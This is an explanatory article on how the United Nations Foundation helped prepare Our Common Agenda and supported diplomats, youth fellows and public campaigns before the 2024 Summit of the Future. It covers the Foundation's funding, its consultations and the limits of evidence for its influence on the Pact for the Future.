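# The United Nations Foundation's support for Our Common Agenda and the 2024 Summit of the Future

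## The Foundation, the report and the Summit

The United Nations Foundation is an American charity that raises money and public support for the United Nations (UN). Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, created it in 1998 with a pledge of $1 billion. It has paid for vaccines and mosquito nets and campaigned for the United States to pay its UN dues. From 2020 it also backed an attempt by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to renew the way governments work together. Guterres set out his proposals in September 2021 in *Our Common Agenda*, a report to the UN General Assembly. One proposal was a meeting of world leaders, the Summit of the Future, which took place in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024. At the summit, governments adopted the Pact for the Future, an agreement of 56 actions.

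The Foundation, which is not part of the UN despite its name, helped prepare the report and raised money for it. It then worked with diplomats, young people and campaigners before the Summit. Its contribution to the outcome is hard to measure because governments negotiated the Pact.

### A charity outside the UN

Turner announced the gift of $100 million a year for ten years in September 1997, at a dinner of the United Nations Association in New York. The United States was then well behind on its payments to the UN, and Turner hoped the money would make a difference and draw in other wealthy donors. According to its own history, the UN Foundation was set up as a non-profit corporation in New York State. Its board then chose the first causes to fund, including children's health, climate change and strengthening the UN itself.

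The United Nations (2023) describes the Foundation as "an independent charitable organization" with an international board, so the Secretary-General cannot give it orders and its employees are not UN staff. It has no vote in UN negotiations and cannot propose amendments. Its employees can pay for researchers, host ambassadors, comment on drafts or bring students to hearings, but they need a government's delegate to introduce any wording they want in the text.

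The Foundation is legally separate from the UN, but personal ties connect them. Kofi Annan, who was Secretary-General when Turner made his pledge, later sat on the Foundation's board for ten years. Elizabeth Cousens, who became the Foundation's president in 2020, had led the American negotiators on the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030.

The Foundation also has a formal link to the UN that few charities have, a relationship agreement that sets the terms on which the two deal with each other. The Secretary-General's yearly report on the UN Office for Partnerships (United Nations, 2022) gives the main dates. Turner established the Foundation on 2 February 1998, and on 1 March Annan set up a trust fund, the UN Fund for International Partnerships (UNFIP), to receive its money. The two sides renewed the agreement on 18 April 2007 and again,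 for ten years, on 23 October 2014. According to Toepler and Mard, the first agreement was not formally signed until June 1998, so UNFIP seems to have started work before its terms were signed. The United Nations (1998) published the text that November.

The ten years following the agreement's last renewal ended on 23 October 2024, a month after the Summit. In July 2024 the United Nations (2024) still gave 2014 as the date of the latest renewal. It is unclear whether the two sides have since signed a new agreement, extended the old one or let it run out.

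When the Foundation approves a grant, it usually pays the money to UNFIP, which passes it to the UN body that will do the work. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, UNFIP agreed that the Foundation could send emergency donations straight to the World Health Organization and its partners, because speed mattered more than following the usual route.

The UN Foundation is not free to decide how some of the money it sends through UNFIP is spent, so a payment from the Foundation may reflect someone else's choice of cause. UN bodies can ask the Foundation to collect gifts on their behalf, because its tax-exempt status makes it easier for private donors to give. According to United Nations figures, such gifts made up about half of what the Foundation sent through UNFIP in 2022.

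Two bodies oversee the UN's relationship with the Foundation, and each meets at least twice a year. The Deputy Secretary-General chairs the UNFIP Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General on dealings with the Foundation. In 2022 the board's other members were senior UN officials, ambassadors who held office in the UN's economic and social bodies, and two people from civil society. The membership list includes nobody from the Foundation.

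The UN and the Foundation meet through the Joint Coordination Committee, which dates from the 2014 renewal. In 2023 Cousens chaired it with Michelle Gyles-McDonnough, a director in the Secretary-General's office. The UN had six people on the committee that year and the Foundation had two. Neither body negotiates on behalf of the UN's 193 Member States, but the committee gives the Foundation regular contact with the office that wrote *Our Common Agenda*, and most campaign groups have no similar contact.

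Some critics think the UN has given the Foundation too much for what it has received in return. In *The UN Foundation*, a study written about twenty years after the Foundation was created, Adams and Martens warned that it might have turned from a net funder of the UN into a competitor for money from philanthropists and governments. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *The UN Foundation*, which appears to summarise the same study for a German political foundation, concludes that the benefits to the UN so far "do not seem to justify this unique agreement". Both texts predate *Our Common Agenda*, so they cannot show what the Foundation contributed to it, but they are a reason to ask for better evidence than the Foundation's own description of its work.

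### From an anniversary to a Summit

The process that led to the Pact began on 21 September 2020, in the first year of the pandemic. Member States marked the UN's 75th anniversary that day by adopting a four-page declaration with 12 commitments, including to protect the planet, improve digital cooperation and listen to young people. They also asked the Secretary-General to report back within a year with recommendations for advancing this common agenda. The request was important because it allowed Guterres to present his ideas as a response to governments rather than as a private project.

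Guterres responded with *Our Common Agenda* in September 2021, after consultations that the Foundation supported. He arranged his proposals around the declaration's 12 commitments. This probably explains why *Summit of the Future* (2024), an account by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), attributes the "12 concrete actions" to the report rather than the declaration. A Secretary-General's report is advisory, so Member States may adopt, change or ignore its proposals.

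Governments took up the idea of a Summit in General Assembly resolution 76/307, passed on 8 September 2022. They decided that the Summit would produce a short, practical document titled "A Pact for the Future", set its five subjects and required agreement on the text in advance, by consensus. Governments were then responsible for the drafting. Guterres could still supply material, and during 2023 he issued eleven policy briefs that turned the broad ideas in his 2021 report into specific proposals. Their subjects included youth participation, outer space, the international financial system and measures of progress other than gross domestic product (GDP), all of which the Pact covers.

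Negotiations ran for about 18 months. The ambassadors of six countries led them as co-facilitators, in pairs: Germany and Namibia on the Pact, Sweden and Zambia on an annex about digital technology, and Jamaica and the Netherlands on another about future generations. The Action Days, two days of events open to outside organisations, came just before the Summit. The Assembly adopted the Pact and both annexes as resolution 79/1 on the Summit's first morning. Leaders are due to review what governments have done about the Pact at a high-level meeting in September 2028.

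### What the Pact contains

The Pact has an opening statement and five chapters, one for each subject that governments had set in 2022. The chapters vary greatly in length, and the one on global governance contains a third of the actions.

| Part | Size | Examples of what governments agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1: sustainable development and financing for development | 12 actions | End hunger; close the funding gap for the Sustainable Development Goals in developing countries |
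| Chapter 2: international peace and security | 15 actions | Protect civilians in armed conflict; advance the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons |
| Chapter 3: science, technology, innovation and digital cooperation | 6 actions | Help developing countries to build scientific capacity; protect Indigenous and local knowledge |
| Chapter 4: youth and future generations | 4 actions | Strengthen young people's participation in national and international decisions |
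| Chapter 5: transforming global governance | 19 actions | Reform the Security Council; speed up reform of the international financial system |
| Annex 1: Global Digital Compact | 5 objectives | Close digital divides; improve the international governance of artificial intelligence |
| Annex 2: Declaration on Future Generations | 13 commitments and 9 actions | Use foresight and long-term planning; assess how policies will affect people not yet born |

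Each annex has its own review. The review of the Global Digital Compact is scheduled for the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and the review of the Declaration on Future Generations for the following session.

### What governments have to do

The Pact for the Future has very little legal force. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can bind Member States on a few internal matters, chiefly the UN's budget and each country's share of it. On most other subjects it makes recommendations. A state that signs and ratifies a treaty is answerable under international law for keeping it, but no state ratified the Pact. A government that ignores one of the 56 actions therefore commits no legal wrong by doing so, and other states cannot take it to court on the basis of the Pact alone.

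Some passages of the Pact repeat duties that exist elsewhere. In Chapter 2, for instance, governments promise to comply with decisions of the International Court of Justice in cases to which they are parties, which the UN Charter already requires.

The Assembly cannot fulfil some other promises by resolution. Enlarging the Security Council requires a Charter amendment ratified by two thirds of Member States, including all five permanent members of the Council, so any one of the five can block it. Six actions in Chapter 5 concern the international financial system, where the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have their own governing boards and do not take instructions from the Assembly.

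Guterres had proposed a special envoy for future generations, and in the Declaration governments "take note" of the proposal. In UN usage, that phrase acknowledges a proposal without committing governments to create the post or pay for it. Guterres called the Global Digital Compact the first "truly universal agreement" on the governance of artificial intelligence. That is a fair description of the number of countries behind it, but the Compact is no more binding than the rest of the Pact.

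Under the rule of consensus, the Assembly adopts a text without a vote if no state insists on one. Russia nearly prevented this on the morning of the Summit by proposing a late amendment to the Pact. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African countries, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to seven. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, so the 143 votes are not a count of the Pact's supporters.

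A text that every state has allowed to pass carries some political weight, since none can easily claim later that others imposed it. But negotiators who need everyone's consent tend to soften whatever a determined government dislikes. At the Summit, Comfort Ero, head of the International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflict, complained of weak language on how climate change leads to war.

A non-binding resolution can still have effects. The Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report or a plan, which UN officials then have to produce. The Assembly can also schedule a review, as it did for 2028, where governments know they will face questions. Ministers who already favour a policy can cite the text when they ask for money at home. All of this depends on somebody following up, and a charity can do some of that work.

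### Activities and results

The Foundation's activities, such as meetings, briefings, fellowships and publications, are easy to count, but only results can show influence. A result is a change that follows outside the organisation, such as a sentence that differs between two drafts of the Pact or a commitment that a government has carried out. Evidence must also connect the result to the Foundation's work, because governments and other campaign groups were often pressing for the same thing.

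An episode from the Foundation's early years shows an unusually clear link between a payment and a result at the UN. In 2000 the General Assembly agreed on a new formula that cut the American share of the UN's costs and opened the way for the United States to pay its old debts. According to the UN Foundation, Turner gave the UN $31 million to complete the deal. The money came from Turner himself rather than the Foundation.

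UN paperwork often blurs the distinction between what a grant paid for and what it achieved. The UN's list of the Foundation's 2023 grants includes one for polio vaccine and one to the Secretary-General's office for "the future of multilateralism", or cooperation among many countries. Under results, the polio entry lists 10.8 million children under five reached by vaccination and related services. The multilateralism entry lists the carrying out of the Secretary-General's vision on the way to the Summit, which is roughly what the grant was meant to pay for. The work may have been useful, but the entry doesn't show what would have been different without it. For the Pact, that kind of evidence has to come from successive drafts, the people who negotiated them, and what governments and the UN have done since.

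## Helping to prepare and pay for Our Common Agenda

In September 2020, governments asked António Guterres to produce recommendations within a year. His office led the work and relied on two outside organisations, the UN Foundation and the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, for much of the consultation. The Foundation hosted meetings with ambassadors, recruited a group of young people to consult others their age, and collected money from other foundations and from governments.

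### The four consultations

An annex to the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021) describes four consultations, which the UN called tracks. They followed a much larger exercise for the UN's 75th anniversary, in which more than 1.5 million people answered an online survey. The survey found broad support for international cooperation, but Guterres now needed proposals.

| Track | Who ran it | Main activities |
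|---|---|---|
| Member States | Guterres, with the President of the General Assembly and the Foundation | Letter to ambassadors, discussions with the Assembly, breakfasts |
| Thought leaders | Guterres | Papers, videos and presentations by experts and former leaders |
| People under 30 | The Next Generation Fellows, with the Foundation as host | Online events, discussions in ten countries, a separate report |
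| The public | The Igarapé Institute, with the Foundation and other partners | Online collection of proposals |

Guterres wrote to every ambassador in October 2020 to explain the process, and he held informal discussions with the Assembly that December and the following July. During 2021 the Foundation hosted breakfasts for Member States on the 12 themes of the anniversary declaration, and young people and outside experts spoke at some of them. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's report on "Our Common Agenda"* describes the breakfasts as informal, so ambassadors could presumably react to an idea before their governments had to take a position on it. Guterres called the Foundation "a key partner in this exercise", but he did not say that any of his proposals came from the breakfasts. The meetings may have changed his ideas or only given governments early notice of them.

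For the second track, Guterres invited experts and groups of former leaders to write on one or more of the 12 themes. The United Nations' *Our Common Agenda References* includes papers by The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, and by Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on gene editing. It also includes a paper by the International Crisis Group and the UN Foundation on preventing conflict, so the Foundation contributed its own ideas as well as hosting other people's.

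In *Breakdown or Breakthrough*, an article published when the report came out, Cousens wrote that the Foundation had long championed two of the report's proposals. One was an Emergency Platform, which would bring governments and others together to respond to a complex global crisis. The other was an alliance to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals for the most vulnerable people. Her statement shows that the Foundation agreed with Guterres, but it doesn't show that he got either idea from the Foundation.

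The Igarapé Institute ran the public track in April and May 2021, posting nine questions on an online platform in the UN's six official languages. Igarapé's *Accelerating Inclusive Global Cooperation* (2021) reports that 1,759 participants in 147 countries submitted 523 proposals. The organisers called the consultation "We the Peoples", but only people invited by Igarapé and its partners, which included think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America, could take part. Each week Igarapé looked for missing groups and asked its partners to recruit them. Some participants wrote on behalf of networks with millions of members. The proposals came from organised groups, so they do not measure public opinion.

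### The Next Generation Fellows

The Foundation had the most control over the track for people under 30. Four organisations nominated candidates: BRAC, a development charity from Bangladesh; Girl Up, a leadership campaign for girls that the Foundation had started; Restless Development, a youth charity; and the office of Guterres's Envoy on Youth. A panel at the Foundation interviewed the candidates, and by January 2021 the Foundation had eight Fellows, aged between 18 and 30. They came from India, Lebanon, Mexico, Nepal, Saint Lucia, Spain, Uganda and the United Kingdom. Aishwarya Machani, the British Fellow, convened the group.

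In February the Fellows held two weeks of online events, after which 20 groups with members from more than 40 countries presented ideas to academics and policymakers. In May the Fellows wrote an interim paper and tested it on more than 20 partner organisations. Guterres's office wanted the Fellows to reach people who had never dealt with the UN, so they arranged discussions in ten countries, including Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico. They found the hosts through a British Council leadership programme, which probably made it easier to reach well-connected young people than others.

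Machani, Amoding and colleagues (2021) reported in *Our Future Agenda* that they had engaged with more than 600 "young thinkers and activists, partner organizations, and decision makers". The UN Foundation's *Next Generation Fellows* later described the 600 as young people, although the Fellows' wording in the 2021 report seems to include some officials and organisations.

*Our Future Agenda* appeared in September 2021 alongside Guterres's report. Its first part deals with education, work and the environment. The Fellows asked for an emergency programme to help children catch up on lost schooling, a global jobs strategy for young people, an end to unpaid internships, and legally binding national commitments to net zero emissions. In the second part, on power, they wanted a voting age of 16 in every country and more young people in parliaments, and they set out a ten-point plan for the UN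 and other international bodies.

### What Guterres took from the Fellows

The Foundation states that several of the Fellows' proposals went into *Our Common Agenda*. A comparison of the two texts supports this, although few of the proposals match closely.

| The Fellows' demand | Guterres's proposal | How close they are |
|---|---|---|
| A Recovery Barometer to track the pandemic's effects by age group and help decide where recovery money goes | A "recovery barometer" to track young people's careers and jobs | Same name, narrower purpose |
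| Guaranteed jobs for people seeking work for the first time | Governments should consider "youth labour guarantees" | Similar idea, weaker wording |
| A blueprint for transforming education, to be ready for a summit in 2023 | A summit on transforming education in 2022 | Same aim, different method |
| A voting age of 16 everywhere | Governments could lower the voting age | Weaker, with no age given |
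| More money and political support for the Envoy on Youth | A UN Youth Office that would take over the envoy's work | Same aim, different method |
| A Contract for the Future, setting out duties to people not yet born | A Declaration on Future Generations | Similar idea, which others also proposed |
| UN Futures, a programme with a leading role for young people | A Futures Lab for forecasting and long-term planning | Similar name, different body |
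| A yearly high-level meeting for young people at the General Assembly | None in the chapter on young people | Not adopted |

The barometer is the best evidence for the Foundation's claim, because the same unusual name appears in both texts. When the report came out, Valeria Colunga, the Mexican Fellow, told the UN Foundation that Guterres had taken up the barometer and the jobs guarantee. She had seen an advance copy only the day before. But Guterres left out the part of the barometer that would have guided spending, and he only urged governments to consider job guarantees.

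The proposals on future generations are harder to credit to the Fellows. Participants in the Igarapé consultation also suggested a declaration, and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, already had one on the same subject. Guterres wrote that his idea of a special envoy built on one his predecessor proposed in 2013.

Global Youth Mobilization (2021), an initiative of six large youth organisations, also announced that its members had influenced the report. The Fellows list it among the partners that helped them, so both claims may refer partly to the same conversations.

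The UN's text is dated 5 August 2021, a month before the Fellows published theirs, so any influence the Fellows had on it must have come through their interim paper and their meetings with Guterres's staff. The Fellows could also have got ideas from the staff in those meetings, and comparing the finished texts cannot rule this out.

Guterres also wrote that the Fellows' work "informed my recommendations on young people and future generations". Volker Türk, the official in his office who had met the Fellows in March, went further in a text for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. He described the recommendations on youth as "responding directly to ideas presented by young people themselves", although he got the title of the Fellows' report wrong. Both men had promised to listen to young people, which gave them a reason to be generous. Still, together with the barometer,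 their statements make it likely that the Fellows changed some of the chapter on youth in Our Common Agenda. The Foundation can take credit for choosing and supporting the Fellows, but the proposals were the Fellows' own.

The Foundation continued the scheme after 2021. Inés Yábar, who had trained facilitators for the first group's national discussions, led a later group of ten, most of whom each focused on one subject, such as justice, climate or jobs. The Foundation also set up a group of eleven Fellows in India with the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, an Indian research institute, to coincide with India's presidency of the G20.

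### Money paid to the Foundation

Two American charities have published what they gave the Foundation for this work. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for a pooled fund on multilateral innovations* lists a grant to help Guterres's office respond to the anniversary declaration. The Hilton Foundation's *United Nations Foundation, Inc.* lists a grant specifically for *Our Common Agenda*. In *Our Future Agenda*, Machani and colleagues thanked ten more donors but did not say how much they gave.

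| Donor | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $500,000 | January to December 2021 |
| Conrad N. Hilton Foundation | $500,000 | June to December 2021 |
| Gates, MacArthur and Packard foundations; Robert Bosch Stiftung | Not stated | Not stated |
| The UN Foundation itself | Not stated | Not stated |
| Germany, Iceland, Slovakia, Sweden and Timor-Leste | Not stated | Not stated |

The Foundation therefore received at least $1 million for the work, and probably a good deal more. Five governments contributed part of the money. Two of them, Germany and Sweden, later provided co-facilitators for the negotiations on the Pact and its digital annex.

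The grants do not show the full cost either. The Fellows thanked 23 people on the Foundation's team by name, as well as Cousens and one of her senior vice presidents. Some may have spent only a few hours on the project, but the donors' records do not include what their time cost the Foundation.

### Money paid out through UNFIP

A second list shows the Foundation's payments to UN bodies through UNFIP, the UN trust fund that handles many of its grants. Three of them, made in 2021 and 2022, are relevant here.

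| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Share of UNFIP total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology | $668,205 | Road Map for Digital Cooperation | 5.6% of $11.9 million |
| 2022 | Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology | $10,000 | Road Map for Digital Cooperation | Under 0.1% of $27.3 million |
| 2022 | United Nations University | $209,000 | High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism | 0.8% of $27.3 million |

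Only the last of these grants followed directly from *Our Common Agenda*. Guterres had issued the Road Map in 2020, before he began the report. According to the United Nations, the 2021 grant supported a coalition to get more people online, guidance on human rights, and studies of the effects of new technologies, especially artificial intelligence. This work overlaps with what governments later put in the Global Digital Compact, but the grant did not pay for the report or the Summit.

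Guterres proposed the High-Level Advisory Board in *Our Common Agenda*. He wanted former heads of state and government to lead it and to suggest how countries could better manage "global public goods", which benefit everyone but which no country can provide alone. The grant went to the United Nations University, a UN research body, which wrote papers for the board and handled its administration from December 2021. The UN labels the grant "phase II", but its list of the main grants for 2021 doesn't include a first phase. The board published its report in April 2023.

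The Foundation also paid for other work in the Secretary-General's office. In 2022 it sent the office $750,000 for climate policy, about $349,000 for a project on sharing data and $186,000 for Global Pulse, the UN's programme on big data. Together these came to almost $1.3 million, about six times the grant for the advisory board.

UNFIP's total more than doubled between 2021 and 2022, mostly because of gifts that the Foundation collected for UN bodies and passed on, including more than $9 million for humanitarian aid in Ukraine. The increase therefore does not show that the Foundation doubled its spending on international reform. Health projects received $7.6 million in each year.

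The total also leaves out the emergency donations for COVID-19 that bypassed UNFIP, which came to $203.6 million in 2020 and 2021.

For 2023, the United Nations named Guterres's initiatives on the future of multilateralism, digital cooperation and UN reform among UNFIP's priorities, along with health and peace. It is unclear how much the Foundation sent through UNFIP in 2024 or 2025.

Adding the two lists together would overstate the total, because the same money can appear in both. If a donor gives the Foundation $500,000 and the Foundation sends $100,000 of it through UNFIP to a UN office, the first list would show $500,000 and the second $100,000, though the donor gave only $500,000. None of the published records shows which donor's money paid for which UNFIP grant, so there is no way to remove the overlap. Money that the Foundation spent itself, on breakfasts or on the Fellows, would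 appear only in the first list.

### Supporting UN staff or running a separate programme

The Foundation helped Guterres by collecting money to assist his office and by running the Fellows' programme itself. It is unclear whether the pooled fund paid for UN staff, outside researchers or the Foundation's own employees.

The case for helping the office directly is that its staff wrote the report, knew what Guterres wanted and could use research at once. The UN was also short of money. In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres wrote that the causes of its recent financial crisis were "not fully resolved" and complained that governments' payments arrived unpredictably. An outside grant could start within weeks. But this kind of help is almost impossible to assess later, because it cannot be separated from the office's ordinary work. The Ford and Hilton grants both ended in December 2021, three months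 after the report came out, so they could not support the office through the negotiations that followed.

A separate programme gave the Fellows more freedom. They called for a tax on billionaires and a carbon price of about $100 by 2030, and they complained that the UN gave young people token places on panels. A UN office could hardly have published all of that. The Foundation stated in *Our Future Agenda* that the content did not represent its views.

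The obvious weakness of a separate programme is that the UN can ignore it. The Fellows avoided this because Guterres had asked for their advice and his staff met them while the report was still in draft. Few youth programmes have that kind of access. Combining the two methods made sense for a report with a one-year deadline. Another advantage of the Fellows' programme is that anyone can compare what they asked for with what Guterres proposed.

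### The dispute over private money

Critics of private funding at the UN worry that it gives donors too much say over what the organisation does, and that charities may draw in money that would otherwise go to the UN. Adams and Martens raised the second worry about the Foundation. Their study came out before *Our Common Agenda*, but their warning fits this case quite well. Five governments gave money to an American charity to support a UN process, although they could have paid the UN directly. It is unclear whether they would have done so, since the Foundation could offer them a project that was already under way, with other donors sharing the cost.

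There is less evidence that donors influenced what Guterres wrote. The Ford and Hilton grants were for the process, and neither grant description includes a request for a particular recommendation. But donors can affect a consultation without requesting anything in the text, because their funding affects who gets heard. The Fellows had a host with a large staff, and their report came out in all six official UN languages, while young people without a sponsor had no such help.

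Defenders of the arrangement can point to disclosure and joint oversight. Each year the UN publishes the recipient, amount and purpose of the main grants that pass through UNFIP. According to the United Nations catalogue, its report on 2023 also lists the members of the two bodies that oversee the relationship. Many charities disclose less about their dealings with governments.

Neither safeguard covers this case fully. The UN's yearly reports cover money the Foundation sends to UN bodies, so they do not show what the twelve donors gave for *Our Common Agenda* or what the Foundation spent on its own activities. In 2023, one of the joint committee's two chairs came from the Foundation and the other from the office the Foundation had been helping. They were better placed to notice wasted money than to question whether the office should have taken it. The Foundation could answer much of the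 criticism by publishing each donor's contribution and how it spent the money.

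## Working with diplomats, young people and the public for the Summit

Once governments took over the drafting in 2022, the UN Foundation could influence the Pact only through its negotiators or the people putting pressure on them. It helped ambassadors in private and ran meetings and a large advertising campaign for young people and the public. The public work is easier to describe because almost everything known about the private work comes from the Foundation itself.

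### Help for negotiators

Co-facilitators write a draft, listen to every government's objections and revise the text until no government objects strongly enough to block it. This is a lot of work even for a large diplomatic mission, and Jamaica, Namibia and Zambia have far fewer diplomats in New York than Germany.

The Foundation's youth programme, Our Future Agenda, took its name from the Fellows' 2021 report. The programme's *Summit of the Future Highlights* reports that the Foundation assisted the co-facilitators of all three texts and gave other governments advice and practical help. The Foundation also supported small island states, which wanted more action on climate change and more finance. Its research for the Declaration on Future Generations drew partly on the School of International Futures, a British organisation that promotes long-term planning. It also drew on Earth4All and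 the Wellbeing Economy, two bodies of work whose supporters think governments rely too much on GDP.

The Foundation also held informal meetings with ambassadors, which it called Open Conversations, to build trust and to get gender equality, digital technology and resilience to climate change into the final texts.

| The Foundation's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 6 co-facilitators | Countries leading the negotiations that received direct help |
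| At least 20 Member States | Countries that received help with negotiations and logistics |
| 10 convenings | Meetings and discussions for Member States, in several formats |
| 85 Member States | Countries that took part at any level, from ambassadors to experts |
| Over 100 ambassadors | Heads of countries' missions to the UN who joined Open Conversations |

The Foundation does not explain how it arrived at these numbers, and they can't all refer to the same meetings. A country has only one ambassador heading its mission at a time, so 85 countries would not normally send more than 100 ambassadors. The Open Conversations may have been separate from the ten convenings, or the Foundation may have counted some ambassadors more than once. It is also unclear whether the 20 Member States include the six co-facilitators. All five figures count help given or people present, so none shows that a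 government changed its position.

Private talks let an ambassador ask opponents what wording they might accept without committing any government. This is harder in a formal session, where ambassadors speak for their governments and positions are awkward to abandon. A charity such as the United Nations Foundation is a convenient host because it has no vote, and accepting its invitation concedes nothing to another government.

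But privacy also makes influence hard to show. Informal talks have no public minutes, and ambassadors have little reason to reveal who gave them an idea. If a host publicly claimed credit for changing a clause, fewer ambassadors would probably attend its next meeting.

Our Future Agenda makes the strong claim that the Foundation supported Germany and Namibia by "ensuring their goals were integrated into final agreements", but it doesn't identify any of those goals or the clauses that reflect them. The claim is also slightly awkward because the two countries were co-facilitators, which are supposed to find wording that everyone can accept rather than promote their own aims.

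Comparing drafts helps only a little. In the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (March 2024), leaders recalled their "obligations to future generations". At the start of the United Nations' adopted *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), they instead reaffirm a "pledge to future generations". Some governments presumably worried that "obligations" sounded like a legal duty.

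The third revision of the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* recognised the role of families in sustainable development, and governments later added a reference to "family-friendly and family-oriented policies". The drafts show that negotiators argued over such phrases, but they do not record who asked for either change, and nothing in them suggests that the Foundation did.

### Young people and the public

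The Foundation hosts and supports Unlock the Future, a coalition of large youth organisations. Before the Summit, the Foundation's youth programme, Our Future Agenda, produced *The Summit of the Future*, a brief for groups that were lobbying their own leaders. It attributes its 12 proposals to more than 170 groups concerned with children, young people or the future. The proposals include debt relief, a minimum tax on very rich people, national youth councils and a UN special envoy for future generations.

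The same brief puts the coalition's reach at over one billion people. This is presumably the combined membership and audience of its organisations, some of which must overlap. A coalition of that size can spread a message widely and may get a minister's attention, but a billion people did not endorse the 12 proposals. The Foundation also invited young people to vote on the proposals in an online survey, but the wording was not neutral. One question asked whether to tax "super pricey stuff" to pay for "important projects in needy communities".

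Unlock the Future and the Foundation also supported intergenerational town halls, where younger and older people discussed climate change, inequality and technology. The meetings were meant to build support for the Summit in people's own countries, where governments decide what their ambassadors may accept. Our Future Agenda describes them as turning global problems into local action, but it gives no attendance figures and no example of a government that changed its ambassador's instructions afterwards.

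The largest public effort was a campaign called Once Upon a Future, built around the question "What if we got it right?" The Foundation gathered ideas for it from over 120 civil society organisations. It showed an animation about children's hopes for the future in Times Square and at the General Assembly. A viewfinder showed people an imagined world that had limited global warming to 2°C by 2100. The Foundation also worked with the UN and the advertising agency Droga5 to make a 30-minute broadcast explaining the Summit to young people.

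The Foundation reports more than 285 million impressions and 228.5 million views. An impression is usually one appearance of a post or advertisement on a screen, so someone who scrolls past the same advertisement ten times adds ten impressions. If each person accounted for ten impressions on average, 285 million impressions would mean 28.5 million people. Views are a little more informative, but platforms define them differently, and some count a video as viewed after only a few seconds.

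Neither number measures whether people remembered the campaign or thought differently about the UN because of it. To find that out, the Foundation would have needed to survey people before and after the campaign, and compare them with similar people who had not seen it. Our Future Agenda says the campaign helped create political momentum for the Pact. It may have, but the viewing figures are not evidence of that. The count of 120 organisations does not measure support either, since a group can contribute an idea without backing the result.

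### The Action Days

Guterres convened the Action Days at UN headquarters on 20 and 21 September 2024. They attracted more than 7,000 people, and the Summit brought together over 4,000, according to the UN Sustainable Development Group's summary, *Pact of the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*. Participants also announced pledges of $1.05 billion for digital inclusion.

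The United Nations' *Summit of the Future Action Days* (2024), a draft programme issued four days beforehand, names UN bodies as conveners of all the main sessions. The UN Youth Office led Friday's programme, when young people questioned Guterres in the General Assembly Hall. Saturday had separate programmes on digital technology, peace and sustainable development. The office of the UN's technology envoy ran the digital programme with two UN agencies. The Foundation had given that office grants in earlier years, but those grants are a weak basis for crediting it with any of the $1.05 billion. Six Friday sessions also had unnamed "partners", so the Foundation may have helped with some of them.

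The Foundation's part is clearer in the side events, which governments, UN bodies and outside groups organised together. The United Nations' final programme, *Summit of the Future Action Days Side Events Programme* (2024), lists 54 events of 75 minutes each, with the Foundation as an organiser of three.

| Side event | Other organisers |
|---|---|
| Civil society's contributions to the UNMute Manual, on opening the UN to outside groups | Costa Rica, Denmark and nine civil society organisations, including Amnesty International |
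| Putting the Declaration on Future Generations into action | Jamaica, the Netherlands and the UN Population Fund |
| Preparing for a 2025 conference on financing for development | 24 others, including Spain, South Africa and several UN bodies |

Of these events, the Foundation probably did the most for the one on the Declaration, which had only four organisers and a web page on the Foundation's youth site. However, Jamaica's mission supplied the contact address, and the Declaration's two co-facilitators were among the hosts. Two other organisations led the event on finance, which took place at the same time. The draft programme also listed the Foundation, to be confirmed, for an Igarapé Institute event on the G20, but the final list does not.

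Our Future Agenda counts ten high-level events during the Summit. The UN's list covers only side events inside the conference venue, so the other seven may have taken place elsewhere or on the Summit days themselves.

### Two proposals from 2021 to 2024

In 2021 the Foundation favoured an Emergency Platform for global crises and new arrangements to protect future generations. Guterres proposed both in *Our Common Agenda*, and both were still among the 12 proposals in the Foundation's brief before the Summit. Governments accepted the general aim of each but not the new powers or posts.

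| Proposal | Guterres's version in 2021 | What governments adopted in 2024 | Others who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charter for future generations | A Declaration on Future Generations | The Declaration, as a non-binding annex | The Fellows; participants in the Igarapé consultation |
| An envoy or guardian for future generations | A Special Envoy working across the UN and with Member States | Governments only "take note" of the proposal | Malta; Guterres's predecessor; the Mary Robinson Foundation |
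| An Emergency Platform | A response triggered automatically by a large enough crisis | A request to consider ways of improving the UN's response | The Stimson Center; youth groups |

The Foundation's fullest argument about future generations is in *Future Thinking and Future Generations*, by a Foundation author and a New York University researcher (Steven and Francuz, 2021). They pointed out that more people will be born this century than are alive now, and expected 85% of them to be born in Africa or Asia. In 110 countries, which they called "Future Majority" countries, more people will be born in the rest of this century than are alive today. Most of these countries are poorer and have less power in international bodies, so neglecting future generations adds to an existing inequality.

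Steven and Francuz asked for a charter, a way to assess how policies would affect future generations, and an envoy or guardian to speak for them. They also warned against relying on a single office. Several countries had set up such guardians or commissioners, and governments had generally tolerated only those with little power.

Their paper is dated November 2021, two months after Guterres's report, but they wrote it as a contribution to the report and discussed it with Volker Türk and four of his colleagues during the drafting. The United Nations' *Acknowledgments and selected references* lists it among the written contributions, with a warning that inclusion is not endorsement. The paper could therefore have influenced Guterres, but ideas could also have passed the other way, as with the Fellows.

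The two texts have much in common. Guterres proposed a declaration and an envoy, and he also stressed that most of the people born this century would be African or Asian. But UN population forecasts were available to everyone, and the idea of a guardian was old. Steven and Francuz themselves credited Malta with proposing one about 30 years earlier, inspired by the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss. The UN's list of sources includes a 2016 paper from the Mary Robinson Foundation that argues for guardians.

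The adopted Declaration commits governments to long-term planning and to assessing how policies affect people not yet born, which is close to what the Foundation's paper recommended. The youth groups had asked for a high-level meeting on future generations, and governments scheduled one to review the Declaration. The proposal for an envoy was much less successful, as might have been expected from the paper's warning about powerful guardians.

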